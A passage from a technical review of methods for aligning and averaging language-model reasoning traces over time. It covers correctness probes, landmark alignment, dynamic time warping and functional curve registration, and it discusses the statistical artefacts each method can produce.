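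| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

Correct and incorrect traces are similar in the early steps and diverge in the late ones. Classifiers using features from the late steps had an average AUROC of 0.83 across layers, with a peak of 0.87, while those using features from the first two steps averaged 0.63. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect trace, in which the classifier ranks the correct trace higher. Length does not explain the late result, since the number of steps alone gave 0.65 and the late features still gave about 0.85 after the researchers balanced the groups by length.

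Question difficulty could still explain part of the result, because the study used one trace per question, so the correct and incorrect traces come from different questions. The classifier also transferred poorly, with an AUROC of 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on general-knowledge questions and 0.60 on free-form answers to grade-school problems. The low AUROC on free-form answers suggests that much of what the classifier learned depends on the response format.

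### Relative steps within one question

He and colleagues developed PAIR (Phase-Aligned Intra-question Reasoning) to handle steps that don't correspond across traces, as well as differences between questions. It starts with 32 traces per question. Software finds the step boundaries from numbered lines, headings and words such as "First" and "Next", but ignores those words if the trace has at least two numbered markers. PAIR represents each step by the average hidden state of the four tokens before the next marker. For the last step, it uses the four tokens before a concluding phrase such as "therefore".

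PAIR then assigns the steps to $K$ slots, where $K$ is the most common number of steps in the training traces. In a trace with $L$ steps, step $j$ goes to slot

$$b_j = 1 + \text{round}\left(\frac{(j-1)(K-1)}{\max(L-1,\,1)}\right).$$

With five slots, a three-step trace fills slots 1, 3 and 5. The steps of a seven-step trace go to slots 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5. A one-step trace fills only slot 1, although its single step is also its last.

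For each slot, PAIR trains a linear scorer on the differences between states from correct and incorrect traces of the same question. These differences cancel out anything that all traces of a question share.

The slots, which the researchers call phases, are relative step numbers. PAIR doesn't detect what the model is doing in a step, so if one solution sets up the problem in one step and another takes three, slot 2 may combine set-up from one with calculation from the other. The method amounts to linear stretching with steps in place of tokens, so it also needs the complete trace.

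There is strong evidence for comparing traces within questions. Ordinary correctness probes averaged an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.72 across questions but fell to between 0.51 and 0.55 within them. The main exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on arithmetic, where AUROC fell only from 0.63 to 0.62.

The evidence for the slots is weaker. The table averages the within-question results over four models and three benchmarks.

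| Method | Where it reads the hidden state | AUROC within questions |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute step | End of the third step | 0.57 |
| Share of tokens | 25% of the way through | 0.57 |
| Relative step | 80% of the way through the steps | 0.64 |
| Before the answer | Last four tokens before the answer | 0.72 |
| PAIR | Last slot | 0.80 |

PAIR scores highest, but its lead could come from its training data alone. It was trained on pairs among the 32 traces, while the other four probes were trained on one trace per question, labelled correct or incorrect. The relative-step and absolute-step probes share training data, but the relative-step probe usually uses a later state, and later states tend to predict the outcome better. A fair test would train PAIR's scorer twice on the same pairs, once with states aligned by slot and once by step number.

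Another comparison in the paper has a similar problem. Hidden states form clearer clusters by slot (a score of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1) than by step number (0.36). However, the slot clusters use traces of one question at a time, while the step-number clusters combine traces of different questions.

The researchers also added the learned directions to the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while it was generating text. Accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.6% on arithmetic and from 42.0% to 47.3% on competition mathematics. Using only the direction for slot 1 gave 83.3% and 47.3%, so the directions for later slots added little or nothing. Adding the directions can therefore affect the answer, but there is little reason to think that each slot needs its own.

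### Windows around an event

Researchers can also shift the traces without stretching them, so that an event falls at position zero in each, and average over a window around it:

$$\bar{x}(u) = \frac{1}{n(u)} \sum_i x_i(e_i + u).$$

Here $e_i$ is the token position of the event in trace $i$, $u$ is the number of tokens after it (negative for tokens before it), and $n(u)$ is the number of traces with data at that distance. Slopes are still changes per token, because the alignment shifts each trace without rescaling it. A capped trace can contribute if the whole window comes before the cap.

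*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) aligned 3,200 traces at the point where the model first arrives at its final answer. The model's average confidence in its next token peaks sharply there and then drops, but the peak is hard to see in a single trace. The researchers compare it to event-related potentials, brain responses that become visible when scientists average many noisy recordings aligned at the same event.

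The peak needs a control because the alignment also matches traces by the kind of token they contain. At position zero, every trace has part of an answer, while the average at other positions covers many kinds of words and symbols. One test is to align the same traces at intermediate results, where a similar peak would appear if models are generally more confident when they write down a result.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROM*, ran several controls of this kind. They took solutions that the reasoning model QwQ wrote for MATH-500 problems and fed them through Qwen3-8B to obtain its hidden states. They trained a probe on 61 traces to separate the last 20 tokens of the first correct solution from the 20 tokens after it.

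| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden states around the true boundary | 85.9% |
| Hidden states around a boundary position taken from another trace | 48.5% |
| Token position and trace length only | 50.3% |
| Single tokens and pairs of tokens only | 63.4% |

Wrong solutions often end with the same phrases as correct ones, so the researchers also applied the probe to the tokens after wrong solutions. Its average score was 0.36 there and 0.80 after correct solutions. A second probe, trained to distinguish the two kinds of ending, had an AUROC of 0.85 within traces that contain both. Difficulty can't explain a difference within one trace, but the comparison used only 11 such traces, and the lower confidence bound was 0.71.

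### When the landmark is in the wrong place

Errors in locating the event blur the average. If the landmark is off by 100 tokens in a fifth of the traces, a 20-token peak loses a fifth of its height in the average. If the errors spread evenly over 200 tokens, a sudden jump becomes a 200-token slope. A group with more location errors will also seem to have a weaker response. Incorrect traces are especially prone to these errors because they tend to be longer, which leaves more places to misplace the landmark.

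Nagle and colleagues first tried to find the answer by matching text patterns, which produced many false matches. If the answer is 42, for example, that number may occur many times in intermediate calculations before the model derives the answer. They switched to a language model that picks out the passage and checks it. They inspected 30 traces by hand, and in 29 the answer had been derived before the chosen point. Wang and colleagues compared their automatic labels with human ones in 100 traces. The labels agreed exactly on the first correct solution in 90 traces and were at most one solution apart in 99.

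Landmarks can also be defined by what a sentence does. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) sorted sentences into eight categories, including analysing, exploring, carrying out a plan and verifying. The best automatic labeller, GPT-5, agreed with human labels on 86% of 7,067 sentences. With such labels, one could align traces at the first verification, whatever its step number.

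An 86% agreement rate may be good enough for estimating how much of a trace is verification, but finding the first verification sentence is harder. Suppose the labeller wrongly marks 2% of other sentences as verification. If 100 sentences come before the first real check, the chance that at least one of them is mislabelled is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or 87%. Requiring two verification labels in a row reduces this to about 4% if the errors are independent, but it also misses checks that take only one sentence.

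### Traces without the event

Traces with a usable landmark are rarely a random sample. Nagle and colleagues could locate the answer in 74.8% of 110,345 traces from Qwen3-8B. The median length was 3,037 tokens for the traces they kept and 5,691 for those they dropped. Wang and colleagues started with 400 traces and excluded 106 with only one solution attempt and 10 with no correct attempt, so their results describe only traces that continue after a correct solution. For the absolute-step probe, He and colleagues skipped traces with no boundary after the third step.

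Leaving out such traces is acceptable if the conclusion covers only the traces that remain. The report should give the number and lengths of the excluded traces for each group. If one group backtracks in 80% of its traces and the other in 20%, that difference is also a result, and an average aligned at backtracks would not show it.

Comparing traces that have the event with traces that don't requires a position zero for the second group. A sensible rule is to match each trace that backtracks at token $e$ with another trace of the same question that is still running at $e$ and hasn't yet backtracked, and to align both at $e$. If every trace's score falls by 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, with or without a backtrack, the matched traces will show the same fall as the backtracking ones. Without them, the fall could be mistaken for an effect of backtracking. A matched trace that backtracks later should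 stay in the comparison, because removing it would select traces by what happens after $e$.

Matching cannot show that the backtrack caused any difference that remains, since the model may backtrack because its reasoning was already going wrong. Researchers could test for a causal effect by generating several continuations from the same point, some starting with a backtrack and some without.

### Counting back from the end

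The ending is the easiest landmark to find, because every finished trace has one. In *Survival models and health sequences*, Dempsey and McCullagh (2013) use the term "reverse alignment" for counting back from the ending. Their example is a blood-clotting index in patients with liver cirrhosis. Patients who survived for three to four years had yearly averages of 69.8, 71.2, 68.5 and 54.2. Those who survived for four to five years had averages of 68.5, 75.7, 72.5, 74.6 and 57.7. In both groups the largest drop comes in the last year of life, which is the fourth year for the first group and the fifth for the second.

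Across all groups, years before death accounted for about twice as much variation in the averages as years since recruitment (sums of squares of 1,133 and 543). Total survival time also mattered, as patients who lived for seven to eight years had high values throughout and no final drop. Dempsey and McCullagh therefore describe the averages as roughly the sum of an effect of total survival time and an effect of time remaining. Researchers can make the same kind of table for traces, with a row for each length group and a column for each interval of tokens. Variation mainly across columns is evidence for counting from the start, while variation mainly across diagonals is evidence for counting from the end.

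A curve counted back from the end can change simply because more traces enter it. Suppose half of the traces run for 500 tokens with a constant score of 0.8, and the other half run for 4,000 tokens with a constant score of 0.4. The average is 0.4 at 1,000 tokens before the end and 0.6 at 400 before, although no score changes. Chan and Wang (2010), in *Backward estimation of stochastic processes with failure events as time origins*, who studied medical costs before death, avoid this by setting a minimum survival time. For traces with a cap of $C$ tokens, the corresponding target at $k$ tokens before the end is

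$$E[x(N-k) \mid k_0 < N \le C], \qquad 0 \le k \le k_0.$$

The same traces now contribute at every $k$. The upper limit is necessary because the data contain no endings beyond the cap.

If caps differ between traces, the finished ones include too few long traces. Chan and Wang correct for this by weighting the finished traces. With a fixed cap for each trace, a finished trace's weight is one divided by the share of all traces whose cap would have allowed its length. In the earlier example with caps of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, 80 traces finished by token 1,000 and another 30 by token 4,000. Only half of the 200 traces could have run past token 1,000, so the 30 long ones each count twice. If short traces score 0.8 and long ones 0.5 at 200 tokens before the end, the unweighted average is 0.72 and the weighted average is 0.67. The weighted average is what a cap of 4,000 for all traces would have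 given. As with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, this works only if the cap is unrelated to how the trace would have continued.

No weighting can recover the endings of traces that run past the highest cap. *Landmarking 2.0* (2021) describes fitting separate models in medical data to patients who died during the study, counting back from death, and to those who survived it, counting back from the end of observation. Researchers could likewise plot capped traces separately, counting back from the cap. Averaging capped traces with finished ones would make no sense, because a trace 200 tokens from the cap may still be thousands of tokens from its natural ending.

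A rise before the end is also hard to interpret if the score influences when the model stops. If the score wanders without any trend and the model stops as soon as the score passes 0.9, every trace ends with a high score, so the average counted back from the end climbs towards 0.9. But at any earlier token, the score was as likely to fall next as to rise. A plot of the hazard of ending against the score, for traces still running, helps to reveal this kind of stopping rule.

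### Average ramps and single jumps

Neuroscientists have long argued over how to interpret such a climb. In the experiments, monkeys watched moving dots and reported the direction with an eye movement while researchers recorded neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* describes the classic result, in which the firing rate ramped up before the movement, more steeply when the motion was clearer, and reached a common level just before the eyes moved. Many researchers concluded that the neurons add up evidence until there is enough for a decision.

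In 2015, Latimer and colleagues argued that the firing rate jumps on each trial, and that averaging over jumps at different times produces the ramp. Shadlen and colleagues replied in 2016 that this analysis relied on unsupported assumptions about when the evidence accumulates, and that jumps explained existing data less well than ramps did. Both descriptions may hold at different levels. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* points out that single neurons can jump while the population's activity ramps.

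Examining single trials did not easily settle whether the signal ramps or jumps. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, a ramp fitted the dopamine signal best in about half of the trials and a jump in the other half, although the researchers favoured ramps on other evidence. They also cite work in which different sampling distributions led to opposite classifications of synthetic data whose true form was known.

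Averages over reasoning traces have the same ambiguity, even without stretching. Suppose each trace's score jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at a single token, and these tokens are spread evenly between 1,000 and 3,000. The average rises in a straight line over those 2,000 tokens, as it would if every trace had climbed steadily. The spread of scores distinguishes the two cases. At token 2,000, half of the jumping traces score 0.2 and half score 0.8, giving a standard deviation of 0.3, whereas traces that climbed together would all score 0.5. Real data are less clear, because ramps that start at different times also spread the scores, and noise fills the gap between the two levels. It therefore helps to plot individual traces and fit both a jump and a ramp to each one.

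*Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains that single decisions were hard to analyse in LIP because scientists couldn't record many neurons with similar properties at once. Researchers who study language models have an advantage here, because they can record every coordinate of the hidden state at every token.

Aligning traces at the largest rise in each curve creates a jump in the average curve even when the curves contain only noise. If a score is constant apart from independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest rise between neighbouring tokens in a 1,000-token trace is about 0.45, and the average of many such traces, aligned at their largest rises, jumps by about the same amount. The landmark should therefore come from something other than the curve under study, such as the text.

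Training can also build a jump into a probe's output. Nagle and colleagues trained a probe to detect whether the answer has appeared. In single traces, its output changes in a sharp step on MATH-500 and programming problems, but often less sharply on the harder AIME 2025 and GPQA questions. However, the probe's training labels switch from 0 to 1 at the token where the answer appears, so a sharp step may reflect the labels more than a sudden change in the hidden states. Projecting the same traces onto a direction learned without such labels would be a better test.

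## Time warping and curve registration

Landmark alignment requires a marker that the researcher can find in the text. Without one, software can search for the stretching of the time scale that makes two curves most alike. Dynamic time warping does this point by point, and registration does it with a smooth warping function. Both methods compute the alignment from the curves being compared, so they can also make unrelated curves look alike.

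### Dynamic time warping step by step

Sakoe and Chiba developed the standard time-warping algorithm in the 1970s for speech recognition, where two people may say the same word at different speeds. Given a sequence $x$ of $n$ points and a sequence $y$ of $m$ points, the algorithm first computes a cost matrix, which holds the difference $c(i,j) = |x_i - y_j|$ between each point of $x$ and each point of $y$. For hidden states, $c(i,j)$ is the distance between two vectors.

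An alignment is a path through this matrix. *A Robust Task-Level Control Architecture for Learned Dynamical Systems* (2025), a robotics paper, lists three constraints. The path starts at the first point of both sequences and ends at the last point of both, it never goes backwards in either, and each step moves one place forward in $x$, in $y$ or in both. The cost of a path is the sum of the entries it passes through. Two sequences of four points already have 63 possible paths, but a recursion finds the cheapest without trying them all:

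$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\{D(i-1,j-1),\; D(i-1,j),\; D(i,j-1)\}.$$

Take $x = (0, 1, 3, 1)$ and $y = (0, 0, 1, 3)$. The recursion gives these values of $D$:

| | $y_1 = 0$ | $y_2 = 0$ | $y_3 = 1$ | $y_4 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| $x_2 = 1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_3 = 3$ | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| $x_4 = 1$ | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The entry for $x_3$ and $y_4$, for example, is $|3 - 3|$ plus the smallest of its three neighbours (0, 2 and 2), which gives 0. The bottom right entry, 2, is the distance between the sequences. Tracing the path back from there shows that $x_1$ matches both zeros in $y$, $x_2$ matches $y_3$, and $x_3$ matches $y_4$, all with a difference of 0. The entire distance comes from $x_4$, which must also match $y_4$ because the path has to end in the corner.

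### Matching a trace that the cap cut off

Whether that cost of 2 makes sense depends on why $y$ stops. If the model ended its reasoning there, the two traces end differently, since $x$ falls back to 1 and $y$ does not. But if $y$ hit the token cap, it might soon have fallen back to 1 had the trace continued.

Open-ended matching handles the second case by letting $x$ run on past the end of $y$. The path must still use all of $y$, but it may stop at any point of $x$, so the cost is the smallest entry in the last column:

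$$\min_i D(i,m) = D(3,4) = 0.$$

All of $y$ now matches the first three points of $x$, and $x_4$ stays unmatched. *Registration for Incomplete Non-Gaussian Functional Data* (Bauer, Scheipl and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 2009 algorithm by Tormene and colleagues, implemented in the R package dtw, that allows for missing beginnings as well as ends.

Open-ended matching gives smaller distances for traces that were cut off earlier. If the cap had stopped $y$ after two points, its distance to any sequence that starts at 0 would be zero. A group with more capped traces will therefore seem closer to the reference, even if its reasoning is no more similar. A fair comparison cuts all traces at the same token position before matching them, and uses a finished trace as the reference.

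### Windows, computing time and length

The matrix has $n \times m$ entries, which is 100 million for two traces of 10,000 tokens each. Comparing every pair among 500 such traces requires about 125,000 matrices of that size. Keeping only every tenth token reduces the computation by a factor of 100.

A window also saves time and rules out extreme alignments. The usual one, the Sakoe–Chiba band, allows only matches with $|i - j| \le w$, which reduces the work from $nm$ to about $w$ times the shorter length. It suits sequences of similar length. For traces of 1,000 and 4,000 tokens, $w$ has to be at least 3,000 for the path to reach the end of both, and a band that wide excludes only an eighth of the matrix. Researchers can instead limit the difference in relative position, for instance to 10% of the trace, but this assumes that linear stretching is already nearly right. If the score jumps at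 token 200 in both traces, the jumps come at 20% and 5% of the way through, so a 10% window rules out matching them.

The total distance summed along the path grows with the length of the traces. Suppose two traces of 1,000 tokens differ by 0.1 at every match, as do two traces of 4,000 tokens. The totals are about 100 and 400, although both pairs match equally well. Dividing by the number of steps in the path gives 0.1 for each. Cuturi and Blondel (2017), in *Soft-DTW*, follow a convention of dividing by the product of the two lengths. This matters little when one of the lengths is fixed, as in their averaging problem, but here it would give 0.0001 and 0.000025, making the long traces look four times as similar.

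Even after this correction, the distance ignores how long a trace stays at each value. A trace that scores 0.2 for 100 tokens and 0.8 for another 100 is at distance 0 from one that scores 0.2 for 100 tokens and 0.8 for 5,000. If duration matters to the comparison, the analysis has to include it separately.

### Averages under time warping

Petitjean and colleagues introduced barycentre averaging in 2011 to average a whole set of sequences. The algorithm starts with a template and aligns every sequence to it. It then replaces each template point with the mean of the points matched to it, and repeats both steps until the template stops changing.

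With $x$ as the starting template, one round of averaging $x$ and $y$ gives $(0, 1, 3, 2)$. The ordinary average at each position is $(0, 0.5, 2, 2)$, which loses the peak of 3 that both sequences contain. The final 2 in the warped average again comes from forcing the ends to match. With an open end, only $x$ contributes to the last point, and the average is $(0, 1, 3, 1)$. One template point may stand for a single token of one trace and 500 of another, so the slopes of a warped average cannot be read as change per token.

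Barycentre averaging can settle on a poor template, because the best path may switch abruptly when the template changes slightly. Cuturi and Blondel's soft-DTW replaces the minimum in the recursion with a smooth version,

$$\min{}^{\gamma}\{a_1, \dots, a_k\} = -\gamma \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-a_j/\gamma}.$$

The result takes account of every path, with the cheapest counting most, and it returns to ordinary time warping as $\gamma$ approaches 0. An optimiser can then improve the template gradually. Cuturi and Blondel tested this on 79 public datasets by averaging ten sequences of one class. The table shows how often their average had a lower time-warping cost than barycentre averaging:

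| Smoothing $\gamma$ | Random starting template | Starting from the ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 3.8% |
| 0.1 | 93.7% | 46.8% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 79.7% |
| 0.001 | 97.5% | 89.9% |

Little smoothing gives the lowest DTW loss, but not necessarily the most faithful average. On a set of heart recordings, both barycentre averaging and soft-DTW with $\gamma = 0.01$ produced a small kink that none of the recordings had. With $\gamma = 1$, the average was smooth and followed the recordings closely. Starting from the ordinary mean often helped the less smoothed methods match the overall shape, but this requires sequences of equal length, which reasoning traces don't have.

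Soft-DTW is also a poor measure of distance for traces. The sequence $(0, 1)$ compared with itself gives −0.55 at $\gamma = 1$, and a flat sequence of four points compared with itself gives −4.14, because longer sequences have more paths to add up. *Soft-MSM* (2026) describes a correction by Blondel and colleagues, which subtracts half of each sequence's score against itself:

$$D_\gamma(x,y) = \text{soft}_\gamma(x,y) - \tfrac12\,\text{soft}_\gamma(x,x) - \tfrac12\,\text{soft}_\gamma(y,y).$$

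The corrected value is never negative and is 0 for identical sequences, but it still depends on length. For two flat sequences with the same score, one with four points and the other with two, it is 0.67 at $\gamma = 1$, whereas ordinary time warping gives 0.

### Why squared error pinches curves

Dynamic time warping can match a single point in one sequence to hundreds of points in the other. Registration instead uses a smooth, strictly increasing function $\gamma$ (not the smoothing constant above). After rescaling every trace to run from 0 to 1, the researcher chooses the $\gamma$ that makes $x_2(\gamma(s))$ most similar to $x_1(s)$. This $\gamma$ maps the common scale to the trace's own scale, the reverse of the landmark map.

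Minimizing the squared difference between the curves, the obvious criterion, can hide a real difference in height by compressing the part of the time axis where it occurs. For example, trace A has a constant score of 0.5, and trace B has the same score except for a plateau at 0.8 that takes up 20% of the trace. The traces are already aligned, and the squared error is $0.2 \times 0.3^2 = 0.018$. A warp that squeezes the plateau into 0.2% of the axis reduces the error to 0.00018, even though the plateau is still at 0.8.

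Warping curves to minimise the squared error between them can distort their shapes, which statisticians call pinching. *Functional Data Analysis of Amplitude and Phase Variation* (Marron, Ramsay and colleagues, 2015) shows this with two bell curves that peak at the same place, one taller than the other. The curves are already aligned, so neither needs warping, but minimising the squared error distorts the shape and reduces the error from 0.500 to 0.024. Penalising rough or extreme warps limits the distortion, as does allowing only simple shifts.

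A more thorough remedy is to change what the squared error measures. The square-root velocity transform replaces a curve with the signed square root of its slope:

$$q(s) = \operatorname{sgn}(x'(s))\,\sqrt{|x'(s)|}.$$

Warping $x$ by $\gamma$ turns $q$ into $q(\gamma(s))\sqrt{\gamma'(s)}$. The extra factor makes up for the stretching, because by substitution

$$\int_0^1 \big(q_1(\gamma(s)) - q_2(\gamma(s))\big)^2\,\gamma'(s)\,ds = \int_0^1 \big(q_1(u) - q_2(u)\big)^2\,du.$$

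Warping two curves in the same way therefore leaves the distance between them unchanged, though it can change their ordinary squared error. *Registration of Functional Data Using Fisher-Rao Metric* (Srivastava, Wu and colleagues, 2011) shows that this distance between transformed curves equals the Fisher–Rao distance, a measure from information geometry that is otherwise hard to compute.

In the example, A is flat, so its transform is zero everywhere. The squared distance from B to A is therefore $\int |x'(s)|\,ds$, the total amount by which B rises and falls. This total is $0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6$ however narrow the plateau becomes, so pinching the plateau does not reduce the distance.

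In the same formula, token-to-token movement in probe scores can hide a real change. Scores in Chrabąszcz and colleagues' experiments moved by an average of 0.26 per token, which adds up to 260 over 1,000 tokens and makes a real rise and fall of 0.6 negligible. Scores therefore need smoothing before the transform. The transform also discards the overall level, so a trace that always scores 0.3 is at distance 0 from one that always scores 0.9. The difference in level may be the most important one for an estimate of correctness, and it has to be compared separately.

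### Separate distances for height and timing

Once the best $\gamma$ is known, the difference between two curves splits into two numbers. The amplitude distance is what remains after alignment, and the timing distance measures how far $\gamma$ is from leaving the time scale alone:

$$d_{\text{amplitude}} = \min_\gamma \big\lVert q_1 - (q_2 \circ \gamma)\sqrt{\gamma'} \big\rVert, \qquad d_{\text{timing}} = \arccos \int_0^1 \sqrt{\gamma'(s)}\,ds.$$

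Suppose two traces have the same jump, 40% of the way through one and 80% of the way through the other. If $\gamma$ is linear on each side of the jump, its slope is 2 before it and 1/3 after it. The integral is $0.4\sqrt{2} + 0.6\sqrt{1/3} = 0.91$, and the timing distance is 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.57. The amplitude distance is 0. Rescaling has removed the lengths of the traces from both distances, so the lengths belong next to the distances in the results.

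The example had to assume a linear $\gamma$ because any warp of a flat stretch fits equally well. The timing distance then depends on the software's default. Scores that barely change for thousands of tokens have this problem.

To register a whole set, Srivastava and colleagues start from the curve closest to the average and align all the others to it. They average the aligned curves to get a new template, and repeat. At the end they adjust the template's time scale so that the average warp leaves time unchanged, because otherwise any warped version of the template would do equally well. They prove that this recovers the common shape as the number of curves grows, provided that each curve is a warped and rescaled copy of one signal plus a constant. The proof does not cover noise that varies from point to point. In a simulation with 21 two-peaked curves that had no timing variation, the method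 estimated almost no warping, which is reassuring for smooth curves but is little evidence about jumpy ones.

Even with a good distance, the data may not determine which differences are in height and which are in timing. Marron and colleagues illustrate this with parallel straight lines. If a score climbs by 0.05 per 1,000 tokens in every trace, a trace that is 0.1 higher throughout is also 2,000 tokens ahead. Bauer and colleagues cite proofs that the split is unique only if a single pattern, present in different amounts, accounts for all the variation among the aligned curves. Otherwise the split depends partly on the researcher's choice of penalties and allowed warps.

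### Registering curves that are incomplete

Most registration software assumes that every recorded curve covers the whole process. When Bauer and colleagues applied the standard square-root method to simulated curves with missing ends, it stretched one curve implausibly far around its peak.

Their own method lets the warp end anywhere. For curves with missing ends, it maximises

$$\ell(h) - \lambda\, n\, \big(h(T) - T\big)^2,$$

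where $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of the curve given the template, $n$ is the number of points, $T$ is the time at which the record stops, and $h(T)$ is where the registration places that last point. Suppose 16,000 tokens correspond to 1 on the common scale. A trace capped at 4,000 tokens has $T = 0.25$. Leaving its last token there costs nothing, while moving it to 0.5 costs $0.0625\,\lambda n$.

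The penalty thus favours alignments in which events happen at the same token in every trace. If stages instead take up a fixed share of each trace, the penalty biases the alignment, so choosing $\lambda$ requires knowing how much the pace varies. Bauer and colleagues free the ends of all curves in a dataset. For reasoning traces, it would make sense to fix the end at 1 for those that ended naturally and free it only for those that were capped.

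In simulations, Bauer and colleagues cut 100 curves off at random times in the last 40% or the last 70% of the axis. The method recovered the warps about as well in both cases, and results were broadly similar when they cut lower curves off earlier. But when they applied the method to 2,484 ground-motion curves from computer-simulated earthquakes, they warned that the late part of the results needs great care, because stations farther from the source recorded weaker shaking and had shorter records. The same caution applies to reasoning traces, since the late part of a registered average comes mostly from traces that finished.

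The earthquake analysis took three and a half hours on five processor cores, although no curve had more than about 60 points. Traces of thousands of tokens would need binning first. *Joint Registration and Conformal Prediction for Partially Observed Functional Data* (2025) combines elastic registration with prediction for incomplete curves.

### Simple warps, chosen on held-out data

Neuroscientists have the closest equivalent to hidden states, with many channels recorded at once and a great deal of noise. Williams, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Precise Temporal Patterns in Large-Scale Neural Recordings*, compared warps of increasing flexibility. For trial $k$ and neuron $n$, they look for a template $\tilde x_n$ and a warp $\omega_k$ that minimise the average of

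$$\big(\tilde x_n(\omega_k(t)) - x_{kn}(t)\big)^2.$$

In the simplest model, $\omega_k$ only shifts the template. A linear warp also stretches it evenly, and a piecewise linear warp can change the amount of stretching at one or more points.

Williams and colleagues first tried the models on 100 simulated trials that differed only by random shifts. The shift-only model recovered the true response accurately, and the linear model did slightly worse because it fitted some of the noise. Dynamic time warping with barycentre averaging gave a ragged template and needlessly complicated warps. They note that this method can work very well on data with little noise and complex timing differences, but neural recordings tend to be noisy, with simpler timing differences.

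Their method has four safeguards. All neurons share one warp per trial, so noise in a single neuron has little influence. The researchers always compare a complex warp with simpler ones. One penalty keeps the template smooth, and another keeps the warps close to the original timing.

Williams and colleagues choose between warping models by measuring their error on held-out neurons in held-out trials. With 100 reasoning traces and 40 directions in the hidden state, a researcher could estimate the templates from 70 traces and the warps from 30 directions, then measure the error on the other 10 directions in the other 30 traces. A warp that only fits noise in the first 30 directions will not reduce this error. In a simulation with five neurons and 75 trials, the procedure correctly picked a piecewise linear warp with one change of rate. In recordings from rat motor cortex, Williams and colleagues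 found a rhythm of about seven cycles per second that was not locked to any behaviour they had measured.

Researchers can also use the method to choose a time scale for traces. Counting tokens from the start applies no warp, counting back from the end shifts each trace by its length, and measuring the share completed applies a linear warp. Researchers can compare all three on held-out data before trying more flexible warps.

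Held-out error is harder to interpret for hidden states than for separate neurons, because many directions in a hidden state respond to the same word at the same token. When the model writes "Wait", for example, a warp fitted to some directions will also line up that word in the held-out directions, so the error will fall even if the traces share no stages of reasoning.

### What exists for language models

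Little or nothing seems to have been published on nonlinear warping of language-model hidden states. The closest uses of dynamic time warping apply it to other data.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, train a language model to imitate customers in service chats. At each turn, a score describes how inclined the customer is to go ahead, and dynamic time warping compares the scores in a simulated chat with those in the real one. Because warping tolerates any difference in length, Chen and colleagues had to add a penalty for it. The reward is

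$$\exp\!\left[-\alpha\,\frac{D + \beta\,|T^* - T|}{T}\right]\eta,$$

where $D$ is the warping cost, $T^*$ and $T$ are the numbers of turns in the simulated and real chats, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, and $\eta$ reduces the reward for scores that hardly change.

*Sensorimotor Alignment* (Xie, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses dynamic time warping to compare the movements of robot arms. Xie and colleagues average the models' internal features into one vector per episode and compare those vectors by angle, so the features don't go through warping. They then correlate the agreement between features and movements with how often robots succeed at tasks. The correlation stayed positive when they varied eight settings, including the warping.

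The case for warping traces rests on growth curves, spectra, movements and neural recordings, most of which have the same features in the same order every time. But a model that backtracks may solve a problem twice and check it in between. No increasing function can match that trace correctly with one that solves the problem once, because one of the two solutions has no counterpart. Marron and colleagues describe a similar doubt about growth data. Some girls have several small growth spurts before the main one, so a "late" spurt may really be the second or third. They consider the Fisher–Rao method the most effective they have seen for matching peaks, but say too much peak alignment can be a distraction in growth data.

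### How warping creates or hides differences

Warping can turn noise into a peak in the average trace. Suppose every trace has a constant true score, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 after binning into 50 points. The highest point of each trace is then about 0.22 above the true score, at a random position. An ordinary average of the traces is nearly flat, but if a flexible warp aligns the highest points, the average has a peak of up to 0.22.

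The false peak is larger in short traces because fewer tokens go into each of their bins, so a group of short traces will seem to have a stronger response after warping.

Registering each group to its own template is even riskier. With 20 traces of pure noise per group, each group's average will have a highest point of about 0.05 by chance. If this peak falls 30% of the way through the trace in one group and 60% in the other, each round of alignment pulls more of a group's noise peaks towards its own template's peak. The groups end up with clear peaks in different places, even though there was no real difference between them. Both groups should share one template, made from equal numbers of traces from each so that it doesn't resemble the larger group more closely.

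Registration can also remove the difference a study is looking for. If one model's score rises 30% of the way through a trace and another's rises 60% of the way through, the aligned averages may be identical, and the difference then appears only in the warps. In Marron and colleagues' wine spectra, the shifts needed to line up the peaks neatly separate red wines from white and rosé, and an analyst who kept only the aligned spectra would lose that information. Plotting the warps by group shows the timing difference.

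### Checking an alignment

A tight fit after warping is weak evidence of a good alignment, because warping methods are designed to reduce the spread between curves. On growth curves for boys, one competing method reduced the spread to 45% of its original value and Srivastava and colleagues' method reduced it only to 64%, yet they judged their own alignment clearly better by eye.

A better check is to run the same procedure on data without common features. Shuffling blocks of, say, 50 tokens within each trace keeps the spread and most of the short-range smoothness but destroys any longer pattern. If the shuffled traces produce a peak as high as the real ones, the real peak is not evidence of a common feature. To check a difference between groups, researchers can shuffle the group labels, as long as they repeat the registration after every shuffle.

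Estimating the warp from one signal and examining another also helps. *Temporal alignment of electrocorticographic recordings for upper limb movement* computed the warp from arm speed and then applied it to brain recordings, so the brain signals did not influence the alignment. For reasoning traces, one could estimate the warp from labels of what each sentence does, then apply it to a probe score and run the test on that score.

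A weaker version of this check is to fit a warp to token-to-token movement in early layers and test whether it also lines up late ones. It should, because *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* reports that token-to-token movement separates correct from incorrect traces across a broad range of layers, whereas movement between layers does so only at a few depths. If the late layers don't line up, that is strong evidence against the warp, but if they do, shared words could again be the reason.

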